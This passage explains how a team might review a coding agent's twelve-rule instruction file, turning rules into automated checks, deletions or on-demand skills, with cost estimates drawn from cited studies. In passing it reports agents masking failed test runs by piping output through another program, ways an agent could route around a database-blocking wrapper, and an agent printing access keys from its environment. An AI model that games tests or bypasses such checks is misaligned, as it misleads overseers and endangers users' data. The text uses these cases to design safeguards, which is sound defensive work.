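The invented file is short, with twelve rules compared to a median of 39 instructions in Chakrabarti's study. It also emphasizes preventing damage more than most files do, since four of its rules guard against serious harm, while Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that few real files mention security.

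In these rules, a migration is a change to the structure of the database. The decision log is a document where the team records design decisions, and a later entry can reverse an earlier one. Conda and uv both install Python packages, and the project has since moved from conda to uv.

| Rule | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests before committing | Code check | A program can run them every time |
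| Never run destructive commands on the production database | Code check | Nobody could fully undo the damage, and software can recognise most such commands |
| Indent by four spaces | Code check | A formatting program can correct the spacing itself |
| Never commit secrets, such as passwords | Code check | Others may copy a password before anyone cancels it |
| Ask before emailing customers | Approval step in the mail tool | Many emails are legitimate, but nobody can recall a bad one |
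| Directory overview | Delete | The agent can list the folders itself |
| "Be careful and write high-quality code" | Delete | It names no action that a reviewer could check |
| Migration procedure, 600 words | Load on demand | Few tasks need it, and those tasks are easy to recognise |
| Do not refactor unrelated code | Keep as prose | Only judgment can tell which code is unrelated |
| Always use conda | Delete | The project no longer uses it |
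| Trust the newest entry in the decision log | Keep until a replay test | The agent may do this anyway |
| Stop and report if the task needs access that was not granted | Keep as prose | Software can refuse access but can't foresee every way around the refusal |

The database and secrets rules also keep a one-line reminder in the file, so that the agent can plan around the checks.

### Building the four checks

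The check on tests should run them itself instead of looking for signs that the agent did. In the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents passed the outdated test command's output through a second program that shows only the first or last few lines. The system reported that program's success, so the test command seemed to succeed even though it hadn't run any tests. The booking company's check therefore blocks a commit if any test fails or no tests ran.

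*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a suitable mechanism for the database. A small wrapper takes the place of the real program, so the agent's command reaches the wrapper first. If the command breaks a rule, the wrapper stops it and prints the rule. Otherwise it passes the command on. An agent could accidentally bypass the wrapper by typing the real program's full path or writing a script that connects to the database directly, so the company should also give the agent a database account that cannot delete production data.

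A scan of each commit can find most secrets, because passwords and access keys often have a recognisable form. But secrets can also leak in other ways. In one of Dhuri's runs, the agent listed its environment settings and printed four providers' access keys, which the test setup had left there. Keeping the keys out of the agent's environment would have prevented this leak, which a commit scan would have missed.

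Indentation is the easiest case. Cai and colleagues advise developers to leave formatting to existing tools, and their data seem to support this. Compliance with code-style rules was 70% before developers changed the rules and 77% afterwards, while a formatter corrects the spacing every time.

Each check needs a trial before it can block anything. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns a user's correction into a lasting rule and, where possible, an automatic check. The system tries the check on three to nine cases, including some that comply with the rule, some that violate it and some the rule doesn't cover. If it can't validate the check, the rule remains written guidance.

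Such trials are worth running because checks that a model writes can be wrong. Sharma's tool produced 788 checks for 12 projects, which flagged 5,435 possible violations in the existing code. People reviewed 384 of these and confirmed 82.8%, so about one in six was a false alarm. The tool deliberately reads ambiguous rules strictly, which may explain some of the errors. For example, if a file says to use one package installer, the tool blocks other installers everywhere.

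### The other rules

The team may never have deliberately chosen to include the directory overview. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* describes a common mistake in which a coding agent generates the first version of the file and the team keeps it permanently, including parts that are no longer relevant. Overviews also did little to help the agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested.

The team might want to replace "be careful" with another safeguard, such as a second model that reviews each change against the rule file. In Sharma's experiment, adding a reviewing model lowered the share of finished changes without violations from 67.0%, when the agent had just the rule file, to 50.3%. However, Sharma counted only violations covered by the experiment's own checks, so the reviewer may have caught other problems. If the team has a particular weakness in mind, it can write a concrete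 rule. Cai and colleagues suggest "always use parameterized queries", which are database requests written so that a user's input can't be run as a command.

The migration procedure becomes a skill, and the main file keeps one line telling the agent to open it before changing the database structure. There is a little evidence that agents act on text they have to open. In the opshin project that Khatri studied, Claude Code launched the slow test suite even less often with an on-demand page (1.67 times per run) than with a rule file of the same content always loaded (2.44), though the comparison covered only a few tasks.

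The evidence on the decision log is mixed. Xu and Wu found that one sentence about which source takes precedence reversed most of the agents' choices, but a similar rule made no difference in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replay test. Xu and Wu's setting also differs from this example because their agents had to choose between an instruction and the code, while here the old and new entries are lines in the same document.

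The team can use a replay test to decide whether to delete the rule for this project. Suppose a reversed decision comes up in one session in 20, following the old decision wastes 20 minutes, and loading the rule takes 0.05 minutes per session. By the earlier formula for deletions, the team can delete the rule after $3 \times 0.05 \times 20 / 0.05 = 60$ clean runs without it, which would cost about $7. The runs should cover many different reversed decisions, because results varied more between tasks than between repeats of the same task in Khatri's simulations.

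### What two of the rules are worth

To apply the earlier formula for a rule's worth, suppose the agent is in a position to damage production data in one session in 1,000. In those sessions it runs a destructive command 5% of the time without the rule and 1% of the time with it, and recovering takes 10,000 minutes, or about four weeks of one person's work. The rule is then worth

$$0.001\times(0.05-0.01)\times 10{,}000=0.4$$

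minutes per session. The indentation rule applies in every session and reduces violations from 30% to 5%, but each violation wastes only 0.1 minutes, so it is worth

$$1\times(0.30-0.05)\times 0.1=0.025$$

minutes per session. The rule that almost never applies is worth sixteen times as much.

The team would find this hard to see from experience. Over 1,000 sessions, the indentation rule prevents 250 violations and saves 25 minutes in all. The database rule prevents one disaster in 25,000 sessions, so it may appear to do nothing for years. Loading a line takes 0.05 minutes per session, so the written indentation rule takes twice as much time as it saves, while the database rule saves much more than it takes.

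A check that stopped every violation would save more time than the written rule does. For indentation, the saving rises from 0.025 to 0.03 minutes per session, so a formatter that takes ten minutes to set up recovers that time after about 330 sessions. For the database, the saving rises from 0.4 to 0.5 minutes. Withdrawing the agent's permission to delete data might also take ten minutes, which the extra 0.1 minutes per session would recover in 100 sessions. A wrapper that takes a full day to build would need 4,800 sessions, which is harder to justify on average savings alone. But an average gives no extra weight to a loss that could close the company, and a small business may reasonably spend more to avoid one.

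### Following all the rules at once

Suppose all twelve rules apply in the same session and the agent follows each one 97% of the time. If failures are independent, it would follow all twelve in $0.97^{12}$, or 69%, of sessions. After the review, only the rules on refactoring, access and the decision log depend entirely on the agent's reading of permanent prose. The agent would follow all three in 91% of sessions.

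| Step | Rules still counted | All followed |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | 12 | 69% |
| After deleting three | 9 | 76% |
| After moving five to checks and the mail tool | 4 | 89% |
| After moving the migration procedure | 3 | 91% |

The agent is no more reliable at the end than at the start, because each remaining rule still fails 3% of the time. Deleting a rule raises the total only because nobody counts its violations any more. Moving a rule to a check is a real improvement if the check works. The shorter file might also make the agent follow the remaining rules more often, but McMillan found no effect of file length, so the calculation doesn't assume one.

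Independence matters more for the twelve-rule file than for the three-rule one. If all the failures fell in the same few sessions, the agent would follow every rule 97% of the time, however many rules there were. If no two failures ever fell in the same session, it would follow all twelve 64% of the time and all three 91%. The 97% rate for each rule matters much more than independence. In McMillan's experiment, the agent followed one simple rule in about 65% of the functions it wrote. At that rate, it would follow all three rules 27% of the time.

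A conflict between rules could lower the rate. Suppose the newest entry in the decision log says every page should use a new calendar component, and the agent is correcting a spelling mistake on a page that has the old one. Replacing the component would mean refactoring unrelated code, but leaving it may mean ignoring the log. Dhuri's agents handled a similar conflict in different ways. The booking company can avoid the conflict by saying in the log entry whether the decision applies to existing pages or only to new ones.

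Sharma's rates of 67.0% with the rule file alone and 88.3% with checks happen to be close to these invented ones. The violations that remained with checks were all in how the code was written, not in the commands the agent ran or the structure of the project. The 88.3% somewhat overstates the benefit of the checks, because the same checks both corrected the agent and scored its work. The share of tasks solved, a more independent measure, also rose, from 53.0% to 57.3% (p = 0.031).

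### Changing the estimates

The database rule ranks above the indentation rule even if one of the estimates is wrong by a factor of ten. If a disaster wastes 1,000 minutes instead of 10,000, the database rule is still worth 0.04 minutes per session. If disasters are also ten times rarer, it is worth only 0.004 and ranks below the indentation rule.

The decisions depend on other comparisons. The table below uses the same assumptions as the earlier cost comparison: reading a request takes one minute, the reader catches 80% of harmful actions, and a wrongful block wastes 30 minutes.

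| Decision | Estimates behind it | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Block destructive commands | One flagged command in ten is harmful and costs 10,000 minutes. Blocking costs 27 minutes per flagged command, asking 201 | Good backups cut the loss to 1,000 minutes. Asking then costs 21 |
| Ask before emailing | One email in 20 is a mistake and costs 10 hours. Asking costs 7 minutes per email, sending freely 30, blocking 28.5 | A mistake costs 100 hours. Asking then costs 61 |
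| Load the migration procedure on demand | It applies in one session in 50 and prevents a one-hour mistake half the time. It loads in 90% of the sessions that need it, so missed loading costs 0.06 minutes per session and the shorter file saves 0.5 | A mistake costs 10 hours. Missed loading then costs 0.6 |
| Keep the refactoring rule | It applies in half of sessions and cuts violations from 20% to 10%, at 15 minutes each. It is worth 0.75 minutes per session | Its worth is less than a fifteenth of this |
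| Keep the access rule | It applies in one session in 50 and cuts violations from 30% to 10%, at an hour each. It is worth 0.24 minutes per session | Its worth is about a fifth of this |

The decision about the refactoring rule stays the same under almost any plausible error in the estimates. But the decisions about the database, the emails and the migrations can all change if the estimated damage is wrong by a factor of ten, so the team should focus on checking those three estimates. For instance, it could time how long it takes to restore a backup on a spare machine.

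"Be careful" can be deleted without estimating any damage, because a rule that doesn't change the agent's behaviour is worth nothing. The checks on tests and secrets are also fairly safe choices. A false alarm from the secrets scan takes a minute to clear, while a leaked password can take days to deal with. The tests check would need to change only if the tests became slow, and it could then run only the tests for the part of the program that changed.

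### A full record

The database rule needs the most complete record, because a later maintainer will probably never have seen it prevent anything. Like Sharma's tool, this record keeps the rule's original wording beside the check generated from it, so that a developer can compare the two.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original wording | Never run destructive commands on the production database |
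| Form | A wrapper that blocks the command, a database account that cannot delete data, and one line in the rule file |
| Trigger | A command that would delete or overwrite data on the production server |
| Consequence | About 10,000 minutes of recovery, and permanent loss of bookings made since the last backup |
| Reason | A review of possible accidents. No deletion has happened yet |
| Exception | An approved migration. The engineer on call lifts the block for one command |
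| Owner | The engineer responsible for backups |
| Model version | The current model and the cheaper one that handles small tasks |
| Test | Nine commands on a disposable copy: three the check must stop, three safe ones it must allow, and three deletions in a test database it must ignore |
| Review date | In six months, or sooner if the database, the backups or the model changes |

The exception needs its own entry because legitimate migrations sometimes delete a column. Without a way to lift the block, someone in a hurry might switch the whole check off and forget to switch it back on.

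### Two decisions open to dispute

Some reviewers would replace the conda rule with "use uv" instead of deleting it. When Mehtiyev and colleagues deleted an outdated procedure from a rule file, agents still went to the old folder in 20 of 80 runs, because they guessed its location from how the code was organised. None did when the file had a corrected line instead. Agents might similarly guess that they should use conda if they find a leftover conda settings file. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents hardly ever used uv unless a file mentioned it. In Cai and colleagues' data, compliance with package-management rules rose from 33% to 98% after developers changed the rules, though these figures may come from only a handful of rules.

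The team could delete the conda line without replacing it, since the booking company's README already gives the uv command and a second copy could go out of date just as the conda rule did. To test this, the team can delete the line and give the agent ten tasks that each need a new package. If the agent chooses the wrong installer even once or twice, a line with the uv command is worth adding. The team has to delete the conda line either way, because Anthropic's documentation, as *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* quotes it, warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two rules that contradict each other.

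Reviewers could also disagree about leaving the ban on refactoring as prose. In Xu and Wu's experiment, when Codex rewrote working code to match an outdated file, it removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. A check that requires approval whenever a change touches more than five existing files would have caught a typical case. But it would also stop the agent each time the agent renamed something that many files use. For rules that need judgment, Sharma's tool compromises by having a model issue a warning without blocking the change.

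By the estimates above, each approval request takes a minute, and the reader catches 80% of unwanted changes, saving 15 minutes each time. The approval step saves time overall if more than about one in twelve large changes is unwanted. The company could use the check to record large changes for a month without stopping any, then count how many it would have refused.
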